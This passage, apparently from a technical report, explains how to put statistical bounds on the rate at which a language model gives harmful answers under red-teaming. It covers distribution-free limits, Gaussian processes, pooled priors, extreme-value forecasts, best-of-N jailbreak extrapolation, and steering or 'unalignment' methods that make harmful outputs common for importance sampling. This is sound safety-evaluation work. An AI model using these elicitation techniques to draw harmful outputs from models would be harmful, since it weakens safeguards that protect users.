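The tuning is harder to transfer to region D. For CIFAR-10, Dwaracherla and colleagues tried prior scales of 1, 3, 10 and 30 and kept the best one for each problem. Choosing the best scale requires known outcomes to score the predictions against, and D has none. A red team could instead hide the attempts from one tested region at a time, predict its failure rate from the others, and choose the prior scale that gives the best predictions. Using that scale for D assumes that D differs from the tested regions by about as much as they differ from one another.

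## Which assumptions can justify an interval beyond the tested inputs?

The interval that an ensemble gives for region D depends on a prior scale that the analyst chooses. Other methods also depend on the analyst's assumptions, because verdicts at tested inputs provide no information about a new input unless the two are related somehow. Analysts usually assume that similar inputs fail at similar rates, that the regions are comparable, or that the highest failure probabilities follow a regular pattern. Each assumption can narrow an interval, and each can be wrong without any evidence of the error appearing in the log.

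### The limit without assumptions

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, derived a limit on how narrow a 95% interval for p(x), the failure probability of a single new input, can be if it must work for every possible pattern of failure probabilities. To count as working, it only has to contain p(x) 95% of the time on average over new inputs from the same distribution as the log, so it may miss p(x) for some inputs. The limit applies when each input has one verdict and no input repeats exactly, which is roughly true of free text.

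Suppose every input fails 2% of the time. The log would look just the same if 5% of inputs, scattered without any pattern, failed 40% of the time and the rest never failed. In both cases 2% of the verdicts are failures, and because no input appears twice, even an endless log could not tell the two cases apart. An interval that assumes nothing has to work in both. Barber proves that when every input has the same failure probability t, the average width of a valid interval with coverage 1 − α is at least

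t / (2α), if t is no greater than α and α is below one half.

For 95% coverage, α is 5%, so the minimum width is ten times the failure probability, or 20 percentage points when t is 2%. An analyst who knew that the average was 2% could achieve this minimum with an interval from zero to a random upper limit, drawn uniformly between 0 and 40%. If every input fails 2% of the time, this interval misses the true value 5% of the time. If instead 95% of inputs never fail and the rest fail 40% of the time, the interval contains the true value for the 95% that never fail and misses it for the rest.

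The limit does not apply to the failure rate of a whole region. Region A's rate would be 2% in both cases, and its exact interval of 1.4% to 2.7% is valid in both. Counting within a region therefore requires no assumption about how failure probabilities vary inside it, but the region's rate may not describe any particular prompt. Barber uses the term "blur" for the average gap between an input's failure probability and its region's rate. Intervals for single inputs can come close to the minimum width only if the blur is small.

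### What repeated inputs change

Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, studied what happens when inputs repeat. An input that has failed once fails again on a second attempt 2% of the time in the first case above and 40% in the second, so repeats make it possible to distinguish the cases. If most of the distribution consists of M equally common inputs, n random attempts contain about n²/(2M) matching pairs. Lee and Barber prove that the width of a valid interval can shrink towards zero only if M is well below n². When it is, the minimum width is proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2).

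For the invented log's 2,080 attempts, n² is about 4.3 million. M is well below that for prompts built from templates with a few thousand variants, but far above it for free text. A useful interval is sometimes possible when M is larger than n, even if most inputs have never appeared in the log. Knowing exactly how often each input occurs does not lower Lee and Barber's bound, so a large collection of deployment prompts without verdicts cannot replace an assumption.

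An analyst can also treat each region as a single input, so that M is the number of regions. Four regions is well below the threshold for 2,080 attempts. Lee and Barber suggest that intervals for region averages may be possible even with more regions than attempts, as long as the number of regions stays well below n². However, their coverage is averaged over regions, so if D makes up less than 5% of the target distribution, a method can have 95% coverage overall and be wrong about D every time.

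Both theorems also assume that the log is a random sample from the target distribution. That assumption fails here because the red team chose where to attack, so the lack of attempts in D is not evidence of how common D's inputs are. If the log were a random sample, 2,080 attempts with none in D would limit D's share of the distribution to 0.14%, and D's failure rate would hardly affect the overall rate.

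### Similar inputs fail at similar rates

The simplest form of this assumption limits how fast the failure probability can change:

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

To apply it to region D, the analyst matches D's inputs with A's, weighting each input by how common it is, and calculates the average distance between matched inputs. The two regions' rates can differ by at most L times that distance. Suppose L is 6 percentage points per unit of distance in an embedding and matched inputs are half a unit apart on average. D's rate is then within 3 points of A's. Since A's one-sided 95% upper limit is 2.6%, D's upper limit is 5.6%. Further attempts in A could bring the 2.6% down to A's true rate, but they could not reduce the 3 points.

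Smoothness also allows narrow intervals for single inputs, but the number of attempts needed rises steeply with the number of dimensions d. When L is known and nearby attempts are averaged, the interval's width shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)). Halving the width takes 16 times as many attempts in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in ten. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, although Barber notes that the rate at which the width shrinks may depend on a smaller number if the inputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface.

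The analyst cannot use the data to choose how smooth to assume the failure rate is. Barber cites a proof that an interval for a fixed input, if it is valid for rough functions, stays wide even when the true function is smooth. Requiring coverage for most inputs instead of all of them helps only to a limited extent. An analyst can measure how quickly the failure rate changes among tested inputs, but using that value for D assumes that the rate changes no faster beyond them.

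Evidence is mixed on whether prompts behave this smoothly. Broadwater and Broadwater found many more hidden failures among prompts close to known failures than among prompts in general. But Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) report that rewriting a query without intending to attack the model can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

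Such jumps can stay within a limit set in percentage points. A rise from 0.001% to 0.1% is a hundredfold increase but adds only about 0.1 percentage points. But a limit loose enough to allow them is of little use for rare failures, because an allowance of 3 points is 30 times a failure rate of 0.1%. Regional averages may vary more smoothly than single prompts, since rewrites that raise the failure probability can offset others that lower it.

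### The Gaussian process

A Gaussian process replaces the hard limit with a probability distribution over functions. Any set of inputs has log-odds of failure that jointly follow a bell curve, and the correlation between two inputs falls as the distance between them grows. A common choice is

correlation = exp(−distance² / (2 × length scale²)).

The analyst chooses an average, a standard deviation σ and the length scale, then updates the distribution with the logged attempts. Suppose the prior average of the log-odds corresponds to a 2% failure rate, σ is 1, and the attempts in region A have established that its failure rate is almost exactly 2%. If we treat each region as a single point, and the log-odds of regions A and D have correlation c, the standard deviation of D's log-odds after the update is σ√(1 − c²).

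| Distance from A to D | Correlation | 95% interval for D | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a length scale | 0.88 | 0.8% to 4.9% | 4.2% |
| One length scale | 0.61 | 0.4% to 8.8% | 7.0% |
| Two length scales | 0.14 | 0.3% to 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Very far | 0 | 0.3% to 12.7% | 9.6% |

The last row matches the interval that prior functions with a scale of 1 gave for D, because A no longer has any influence there. The length scale affects how quickly the interval widens away from the data. If the analyst thinks D is half a length scale away when it is really two length scales away, the upper limit will be 4.2% instead of 9.4%.

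The model also works on log-odds, so it is sensitive to the kind of jump that Angell and colleagues found. With a σ of 1, a hundredfold difference in odds between two nearby prompts is extremely unlikely. To allow for it, the model would need a larger σ or a separate random term for each prompt.

### Regions are comparable

An analyst who has no useful measure of distance can treat the regions as exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the verdicts, the analyst has no reason to expect a higher failure rate in one region than in another. The analyst can then model the regions' rates as random draws from a common distribution, estimate that distribution from well-tested regions, and use it as a prior for the others. Statisticians call this partial pooling because each region's estimate combines its own attempts with evidence from the rest.

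Suppose a red team has tested many other regions of the same model, and their failure rates follow a Beta(1, 49) distribution. The beta distribution describes quantities between 0 and 1, and this one has an average of 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. After k failures in n attempts, the updated distribution for a region is

Beta(1 + k, 49 + n − k).

If k is zero, the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/(49 + n)), the formula for a log with no failures and 49 extra attempts. Region C's limit falls from 7.2%, based on its own attempts alone, to 1 − 0.05^(1/89), or 3.3%. Region B's falls from 11.3% to 5.2%. Region D has no attempts of its own, so its limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/49), or 5.9%.

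D's figure comes entirely from the prior. It means only that 95% of regions of this kind have failure rates below 5.9%. C's limit combines 40 real attempts with the equivalent of 49 borrowed ones, so it depends on the prior too. Other priors with the same average of 2% give different limits:

| Prior | How regions' failure rates vary | Limit for C | Limit for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(5, 245) | Most are fairly close to 2% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
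| Beta(1, 49) | Most are below 2%, some are several times higher | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Beta(0.25, 12.25) | Most are near zero, a few are very high | 2.3% | 9.7% |

Changing from the second prior to the third lowers C's limit and raises D's. If most regions are almost perfectly safe, the absence of failures in C's tests is evidence that C is one of them, while D could still be one of the few bad ones. To choose between these priors, the analyst has to know how much failure rates vary between regions, which takes data on many regions. The invented log has only three tested regions, and only A's rate is known precisely.

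The coverage of these limits is again an average over regions. If C's true rate were 7%, its limit would be too low whenever its 40 attempts produced two failures or fewer, which would happen 46% of the time. The average makes up for this because limits for safer regions are above the true rate more than 95% of the time. Average coverage may be acceptable for an overall assessment of the model, but not for a claim about C alone.

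Exchangeability fails for D if the red team avoided it for a reason connected with its risk. For example, D's topics may require rare expertise, which could have both kept testers away and made it harder for developers to train the model to refuse. If the chance of leaving a region untested is proportional to its failure rate, D's failure rate has a Beta(2, 49) distribution, with a mean of 3.9% and a 95% upper limit of 9.1%. The original limit of 5.9% would then be too low about 20% of the time instead of 5%. The bias could also go the other way, for example if the team skipped D because a reliable filter already blocked its inputs. No one can tell from the log why D is empty, so the red team should record its reasons.

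### The highest failure probabilities follow a pattern

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict the worst query in a large deployment from a much smaller evaluation. This is possible even if no response in the evaluation was a failure, because p(x) can be measurably above zero for a query that has produced only acceptable responses so far.

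1. Estimate p(x) for each evaluation query, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to its outputs or by sampling many responses.
2. Convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n exceeds, and convert it back to a probability.

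A straight line in step 3 means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The factor is then two thirds, so one query in 10,000 should have a failure probability above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should have one above 1.7%. The highest values from many distributions, but not all, approach such a line.

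To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. For most tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling and grading responses. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority must have been very far off. A log-normal curve fitted to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

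They also forecast the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a threshold, which is closer to a failure rate. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude (a factor of six), compared with more than three orders for the log-normal curve. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the highest probabilities often followed a similar line.

These results are forecasts without intervals, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. An analyst could refit the line to bootstrap resamples of the queries, but the resulting interval would reflect only the noise in the ten highest scores. It would not account for a tail that departs from the fitted line, or for a kind of query missing from the evaluation.

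In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analysed two ways a forecast can be too low. The forecast is too low if high scores are more common than a straight line implies, and it can be far too low if deployment includes a rare and risky kind of input that is absent from the evaluation. Random noise tends to push the forecast up when the line is fitted to ten scores, which may explain why only a third of the original forecasts were too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

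The sample contains no inputs from region D, so this method cannot produce a limit for D. It is also weak in C, where the ten highest scores would be a quarter of the 40 prompts, too large a share to represent an extreme tail well. It is better suited to a region where the red team can generate thousands of prompts from the target distribution but cannot grade enough responses to see a failure.

Measuring very small probabilities by direct sampling takes many responses. Angell and colleagues instead alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, then weight each response by how much less likely it is under the original model. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They also report that such estimates can predict both average and worst-case harm on unseen queries.

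### From 100 attempts per prompt to 1,000

SABER, a method from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, extrapolates to more attempts on each harmful request. It predicts the share of requests for which an attack succeeds at least once in N attempts. The method assumes that success probabilities vary across requests according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β. It estimates both from the number of successes for each request, then calculates

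share broken after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − share broken after n attempts) × (n/N)^α.

If 60% of requests are broken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts that 80% will be broken after 1,000. A small α means that many requests have success probabilities near zero, so the share broken rises slowly with more attempts.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with every combination of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true shares, then gave SABER a random 100 of those attempts. Its predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, while those of a simpler method were off by 12.04 points. The simpler method treats each request's observed success rate as its true probability, so it assumes that a request with no successes in 100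 attempts can never succeed. In a related test, SABER was given data on only 40 of the 159 requests and its average error was 2.9 points, which suggests that the fitted distribution carries over to other requests from the same benchmark.

SABER's predictions were too low in nine of the twelve combinations, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety estimate. The largest error was a prediction of 82.5% when the true share was 88.6%. The beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine combinations and fitted worst when unusually many requests had success rates near 0 or 100%. *Depth, Not Breadth (2026)* found the same problem in an independent test, where some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others never did.

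Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a fraction of requests can never succeed. But 100 attempts without a success cannot distinguish such a request from one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, so the estimate of that fraction still depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

The method also provides a confidence interval, calculated by putting the upper and lower limits for α into the formula. In the example, limits of 0.24 and 0.36 would give an interval of 77% to 83%. This calculation treats the share broken after 100 attempts as exact and the beta distribution as correct, so the real uncertainty is greater. If none of the requests had succeeded in the first 100 attempts, the best-fitting distribution would put all the probability at zero, and SABER would predict 0% for any number of attempts, which is the same weakness the bootstrap has in region C.

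### Reporting several assumptions at once

An analyst can report a separate limit for each assumption, so readers can see how much of the result comes from the log. This table gives one-sided 95% upper limits for C and D. In the Gaussian process, C and D are each one length scale from A.

| Assumption, in addition to random sampling within tested regions | Limit for C | Limit for D |
|---|---|---|
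| None | 7.2% | 100% |
| Failure rate within 3 points of A's | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Gaussian process with the settings above | 3.8% | 7.0% |
| Regions comparable, Beta(1, 49) prior | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| As above, but riskier regions are more likely to be untested | 3.3% | 9.1% |

The highest limit in a set of rows is valid as long as at least one of those rows' assumptions is true, because raising a valid limit cannot make it invalid. An analyst who is confident that at least one of the last four rows' assumptions is true can report 9.1% for D. For the rows with a prior, "valid" means correct on average over regions. An analyst who sees the results and then picks the assumption with the lowest limit is relying on that assumption alone.

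An analyst can also give each assumption a probability and combine the resulting distributions. When there are no data, a small doubt about an assumption can greatly raise the upper limit. Suppose the analyst is 95% confident in the Beta(1, 49) prior for D and otherwise considers all failure rates from 0 to 100% equally likely. D's upper limit rises from 5.9% to 10.1%. With 90% confidence in the prior, it rises to 50%, and with 80% confidence, to 75%. Once the doubt exceeds the limit's 5% error allowance, the limit depends almost entirely on which failure rates the analyst considers likely if the assumption is wrong.

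In region C, the same 10% doubt leaves the limit at 3.3%. If all failure rates were equally likely, 40 clean attempts would be very improbable, so observing them reduces the probability of that alternative from 10% to about 0.5%. A more moderate alternative, such as a failure rate of around 5%, would be harder to rule out and would raise C's limit more. In region D, every alternative keeps its original probability because there were no attempts.

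## When is it better to collect new samples than to resample old ones?

The invented log contains no attempts in region D, so no resample of it will either, however many an analyst draws. If one new attempt in D ends without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper limit on D's failure rate falls from 100% to 95%. After ten attempts without a failure the limit is 26%, and after 40 it is 7.2%, the same as C's.

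Resampling takes only computing time, and it works well in region A, where the log has 40 failures. In regions C and D, a lower limit requires either an assumption or more attempts.

### How many attempts region C needs

Rearranging the earlier formula for a clean log gives the number of attempts needed for an upper limit of L:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − L).

A limit of 1% takes 299 clean attempts, which is 259 more than C has. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995, or 2,955 more.

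The red team cannot count on the 259 new attempts producing no failures. The chance of that is only 27% if C's true failure rate is 0.5%, and 77% if it is 0.1%. A team therefore has a good chance of showing that a failure rate is below a given limit only if the true rate is about a tenth of that limit or lower.

If one attempt fails, a limit of 1% requires 473 attempts in total. But a team that plans 299 attempts and extends the test to 473 after seeing one failure gets two chances to pass, so a region with a true rate of 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The team should set the rule for extending the test before testing starts, and calculate the limit for that rule.

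Estimating a rate takes far more attempts than bounding it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a study of models that almost never fail, Kim, Gu and colleagues consider a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Estimating that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10 million responses with direct sampling. Most of the methods below are meant to need fewer responses.

### Rare outputs and rare prompts

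Suppose two regions both have a failure rate of 0.1%. In the uniform region, every prompt fails in one response out of 1,000. In the concentrated region, one prompt in 1,000 fails every time and the others never fail. If a red team draws m random prompts and collects k responses to each, the variance of the observed rate is

Var(p(X))/m + E[ p(X)(1 − p(X)) ]/(mk).

Collecting more responses per prompt reduces only the second term, the variance within prompts. That term is zero in the concentrated region, where 1 in 1,000 prompts always produces a failure and the rest never do. A team that sends 40 prompts there 500 times each has a 96% chance of seeing no failures in 20,000 responses. If it sent 20,000 different prompts once each, it would see about 20 failures. If new prompts are easy to obtain, one response per prompt is always at least as good as resampling for the same total number of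 responses.

Real models fall between these extremes. Angell and colleagues sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled each word according to its probability, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 responses. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%, so most requests to that model produced no harmful answers.

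Several recent methods estimate a tiny failure probability for one prompt from far fewer responses than direct sampling needs. Their results do not carry over to other prompts, even similar ones. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia less than once in a million responses, but their estimate for a reworded version was 19%.

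### Importance sampling

Most methods for a single prompt use importance sampling, which draws responses from an altered model that fails more often and weights them to recover the original model's rate. The weights work like those that correct for a red team's uneven choices, except that the analyst designs the sampling in advance. If the original model writes response y with probability p(y) and the altered model writes it with probability q(y), then for n responses

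estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum of p(y)/q(y) over the failures.

The estimate is unbiased if the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

Suppose a model fails in two ways. It gives dangerous instructions as a list in 0.06% of responses and as a story in 0.04%, so its failure rate is 0.1%. An altered model writes the list 40% of the time and the story 0.1% of the time. Each list then has a weight of 0.06/40 = 0.0015, and each story has a weight of 0.04/0.1 = 0.4.

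A sample of 100 responses from the altered model will typically contain 40 lists and no stories. The estimate is then 40 × 0.0015/100 = 0.06%, with a bootstrap interval from about 0.05% to 0.08%, which excludes the true rate. About one sample in ten includes a story. With 40 lists and one story, the estimate rises to 0.46%, and 87% of it comes from that single response. The estimates average to the true rate over many repetitions, but almost none of them is close to it.

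Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, divide the variance of such an estimate into two parts. As a fraction of the squared failure rate, it is

(1/n) × [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ],

where r is the share of altered responses that fail and D measures how unevenly the alteration raises the probabilities of different failures. In the example, the first term in brackets is 1.5 and the second is 158. The 100 altered responses are therefore worth only about 625 direct ones. If the altered model had made lists and stories 400 times more common alike, D would be zero and the same 100 responses would be worth about 67,000.

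An analyst cannot measure D reliably from the sample. The altered model rarely writes the failures that contribute most to D, so the sample usually lacks them.

### Four methods for a single prompt

For their tail-risk estimator, Angell and colleagues steer a model by taking the average difference between its internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, then adding a multiple of that difference to its activations as it writes. To keep the importance weights moderate, they can blend the steered model's word probabilities with the original's, or let the original model take over after the first few words. They use a tenth of the requests to choose one combination of settings.

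Estimates from 1,000 steered responses per request generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. The comparison left out requests that had no failures in the direct sample, so it does not test rates below 1 in 10,000. Some of the steered estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* measures failures that safety training has made rare. It uses two versions of a model, from before and after the training.

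1. For each possible next token (a word or part of a word), calculate how much the training changed its log-probability. Reverse that change, then push further in the same direction by an adjustable amount α. The trained model corresponds to α = −1 and the earlier model to α = 0, and failures become common at higher values.
2. Generate responses at several values of α without judging them, and measure how far their probabilities have moved from the earlier model's. Use this to choose a value at which failures should be common but not close to universal.
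3. Judge 1,024 new responses at that value. Calculate the failure rate and the slope of its logarithm, then extend a straight line back to α = 0 and α = −1.

The slope comes from the same 1,024 responses. It is the rate at which a failure's log-probability rises with α, averaged over the failures.

In the paper's main example, 124 of 1,024 responses failed at α = 4.5, a rate of 12.1%. If the slope were 1.5, the rate at α = −1 would be 12.1% × e^(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 3 in 100,000. If the slope were 1.7, the rate would be about 1 in 100,000, so an error of 0.2 in the slope changes the estimated rate by a factor of about three.

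Of 41 estimates for a small coding model, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts. As a check, ALE also calculates an importance-sampling estimate from the same failures. In one test, the altered model produced none of the failing programs that the trained model had written. The importance-sampling estimate was 1.3% of the directly counted rate, and its bootstrap interval ran from only 0.8% to 2% of that rate. In another test, one heavily weighted failure made the estimate 11 times too high.

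The straight-line fit did better in both of those tests, but elsewhere its estimates were five times too high and eight times too low. On the 12 harder targets, only seven of its 95% bootstrap intervals were consistent with the direct count. Resampling the failures reflects uncertainty in the slope at one value of α but not the possibility that the true relationship is curved.

In iterative unalignment, Yang and colleagues train a temporary copy of the model to fail. Failures are too rare at first to guide the training, so they train the copy to raise a substitute score that every response has, such as the average log-probability of a forbidden word. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original and grows when the importance weights become uneven.

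Most of the 319 test events were the appearance of one chosen word in a short text, because the true probability of such an event can be calculated precisely from the model's next-word probabilities. For events with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million, 128 responses from the trained copy of GPT-2 Small were usually enough to estimate the probability within a factor of about 15. For events between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method used less than 1/800 of the computing that direct sampling would need, including the computing for training.

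The training uses 38,400 responses for each event, which is wasteful when failures are less rare. For a three-word sequence with a probability of 0.26%, the method used about 59 times as many responses in total as direct sampling. In the same series of tests, the two methods needed roughly the same number at a probability of 3 in 100,000. The training also has to check whether each response contains the event. A word search can do this easily, but for harmful answers a judge would have to assess all 38,400 responses.

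*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged. Its "ensemble" is a set of unfinished responses, not a set of trained estimators.

1. Start many responses with equal weights, and pause them after a few tokens.
2. Group the unfinished responses by how they seem to be developing, using the model's internal activations early on and a harmfulness score later.
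3. Copy responses in small groups and drop some from large ones until the groups are about equal in size. Share each group's total weight equally among its members.
4. Continue to the next pause and repeat. At the end, add up the weights of the responses that fail.

For example, suppose two of 100 responses are turning violent. Together they have a weight of 2%. If the method replaces them with 25 copies, each copy has a weight of 0.08%. If five of the copies end in failure, they add 0.4 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

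The estimate is unbiased no matter how the analyst forms the groups, but poor groups make it less precise. In the main test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story with a probability of 1.24 in 100,000. The average estimate over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each was within 4% of that rate. But the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 in 100,000, more than the rate itself, so even the average of 40 runs had a standard error of about a quarter of the rate. Direct sampling would have had a standard deviation of 2.9 in 100,000 with the same number of samples, so it would have needed about twice as many to be as precise.

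Liu and colleagues also ran Angell and colleagues' steering method on this prompt. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, higher than that of direct sampling, which suggests that efficiency gains measured on one task may not hold on another.

Weighted ensemble sampling has a clear advantage when the definition of failure changes. In another test, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting the samples, then reused those samples. At the lowest threshold, errors were between 1% and 14% with weighted ensembles, compared with 58% with steering, which had concentrated on responses that met the original definition.

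| Method | Verdicts | Lowest rate checked | Saving over direct sampling | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail-risk estimator | 500 to 1,000 per prompt, plus a pilot | 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer responses | Model weights, examples of harmful behaviour |
| ALE | 1,024 per batch | About 1 in 100,000 | About 350 times fewer verdicts in the main example | Token probabilities from two versions of the model |
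| Iterative unalignment | 38,400 in training, then 128 or more | 1 in a billion | Over 800 times less computing for very rare events, none for common ones | Model weights, a substitute score |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | 14,336 | 1 in 80,000 | About 2 times fewer responses | Internal activations, a score for unfinished text |

None of these studies demonstrates an interval with reliable coverage. Angell et al. and Yang et al. report point estimates and compare them with reference values. ALE's bootstrap intervals have the faults described above. Liu et al. prove that their estimate follows a bell curve when the sample is large enough, which could justify a normal interval, but at 14,336 samples that interval would extend well below zero.

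### Choosing prompts within a region

For a region, the analyst has to choose prompts as well as responses. In Kim and colleagues' templated questions, failures clustered around certain values. About 82% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures on one school mathematics template came from such values, including those that required multiplying 35 by 43. By sampling failure-prone values more often, Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer responses than uniform sampling would have required.

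The saving depends on how many failures lie outside the known weak spots. Suppose 1% of a region's inputs produce 82% of its failures, and the analyst divides the tests optimally between those inputs and the rest. The saving is only 3.8-fold, because finding the remaining 18% of failures still requires sampling from the other 99% of inputs. With only two groups of inputs, a 156-fold saving requires fewer than 1 in 156 failures to lie outside the weak spots.

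Weak spots may be harder to define for free-text attacks than for templated ones, where it is easy. Kim and colleagues use the standard error to state how much direct sampling is needed, but a small standard error does not guarantee that a confidence interval has its stated coverage when the sample could be missing a few heavily weighted failures.

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses results from other models to predict which questions a new model will get wrong. It fits a Gaussian process in which two questions are related if other models tend to succeed or fail on both together. It then chooses the question whose answer would most reduce the variance of the estimated average score. After each answer, it updates its predictions for all the questions, including the unanswered ones.

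The method got within one percentage point of the true error rate with 8 to 65 times fewer questions than competing methods. Much of that gain came from the other models' results. When Gemini 2.5 Flash answered a random 1% of the questions in StrategyQA, a reasoning test, averaging its scores gave a typical error of 6.2 points. Adding the Gaussian process reduced the error to 1.5 points, and also using it to choose the questions reduced it to 1.1.

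A red team could use the same approach to learn about region D from older models already tested there. This assumes that the new model shares their weaknesses. In tests, poorly matched models increased the error by a factor of up to 100, so ProEval makes no estimate if it finds fewer than three similar models.

An error of one percentage point is also far too large for rare failures, because an analyst who always reported a rate of zero would do at least that well in any region with a failure rate below 1%. An analyst could calculate an interval from the Gaussian process's variance. But the Gaussian process treats pass-or-fail results as if they followed a bell curve, and the researchers evaluated the accuracy of its point estimates, not the coverage of such intervals.

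Some methods look for failures without estimating an overall failure rate or a confidence interval. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, designed one such method only to find varied failures, and tested it on robots and driving software. "Coverage" in the title means how widely the tests are spread. The method first tries many scenarios on a cheap substitute, such as a simulator, then uses a limited number of real tests to learn where the substitute is wrong. It picks scenarios that are likely to fail and unlike those already tested, and it found up to twice as many failures as competing methods.

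### When ensemble spread is a good guide

An ensemble of trained estimators can also suggest where to test next. The obvious choice is the input on which its members disagree most, but that is not always the input that would improve a region's estimate most. The criterion in ProEval suggests a better one. For a Gaussian process, one new attempt at input x reduces the variance of the regional average by

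Cov(prediction at x, regional average)² / (Var(prediction at x) + variance of one verdict).

An analyst can estimate the covariance and variance from the ensemble by comparing each member's prediction for x with its average for the region.

Suppose the members predict a failure rate of about 2%, and their regional averages have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. For a typical input, their predictions have a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.7 with the regional average. For an unusual input, the standard deviation is 4 points but the correlation is only 0.3. A verdict with a 2% chance of failure has a variance of 196 squared points. One attempt at the typical input therefore reduces the variance of the regional average by about 0.019 squared points, compared with 0.013 for the unusual input, even though predictions for the unusual input are twice as spread out.

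Even the better choice removes only about 1% of the variance, so the analyst should compare batches of attempts and give more weight to regions that make up more of the target distribution.

Spread is a useful guide to collecting new attempts when the members disagree because they lack data. If random seeds cause most of the disagreement, as in the earlier example for region B, adding members reduces the uncertainty more than collecting attempts does, and takes fewer resources. The spread of individual verdicts is not a useful guide because it reflects outcome noise, which more attempts do not reduce.

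A small spread can also be misleading, for example when the log contains no failures, so each region should get a minimum number of attempts whatever the ensemble predicts.

Looking for unfamiliar inputs has the opposite weakness. When Parashar and colleagues chose tests for novelty alone on KITTI, a set of real driving scenes, they found fewer than half as many failures as with their full method, though the failures were more widely spread (a score of 0.91 against 0.78). When they dropped novelty and variety from the criteria, they found a third more failures than with the full method, but the failures were much more alike. A team that wants new kinds of failure needs to select tests for both predicted risk and novelty.

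### Dividing a budget between finding and measuring

Attempts chosen because they are likely to make the model fail cannot go into the exact formula. ProEval has a separate mode for finding failures, and 48% of the StrategyQA questions it selected made the model fail, compared with 17% of randomly chosen ones. The 48% measures how well the search finds failures, and using it as the model's failure rate would overstate that rate by a factor of almost three.

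A red team can avoid this confusion by setting aside the measuring budget first and spending it last.

1. Choose the upper limit L that each important region has to meet, and reserve about 3/L attempts for it. Reserve about 4.7/L instead if the region should still pass after one failure.
2. Spend the rest of the budget on finding failures. Use attackers, an estimator's predictions and ensemble spread to choose the attempts, and keep their results out of the measured rate.
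3. Repair the model. Any earlier measurement applies to the old version.
4. Spend the reserve on random draws from the target distribution within each region, with one response per prompt and no early stopping. Calculate the exact limit from these attempts alone.

Suppose a red team has 1,000 new attempts and wants an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate in both C and D. It reserves 299 attempts for each region and has 402 left for the search. If the model has not changed and C's 40 old attempts were random draws, they can count towards C's 299, which frees 40 more attempts for the search. If both limits have to hold together with 95% confidence, each region needs 368 clean attempts. Without the old attempts, that leaves 264 for the search.

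The two parts of the budget can give results that look contradictory. Attackers might find a failure in D that still occurs after the repairs, while all 299 random attempts there produce no failures. The team should report both results, since D's failure rate can be below 1% without being zero.

This rule does not work when the required limit is very low. A limit of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 attempts per region without a failure, so a team with 1,000 cannot get close to it by counting failures. The team should instead put most of its budget into the search, and use importance sampling to measure how often the model fails on the worst prompts it finds. Those measurements apply only to those prompts, and the limit for the whole region still depends on its few random attempts.

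## How can one test whether the intervals contain the true rate?

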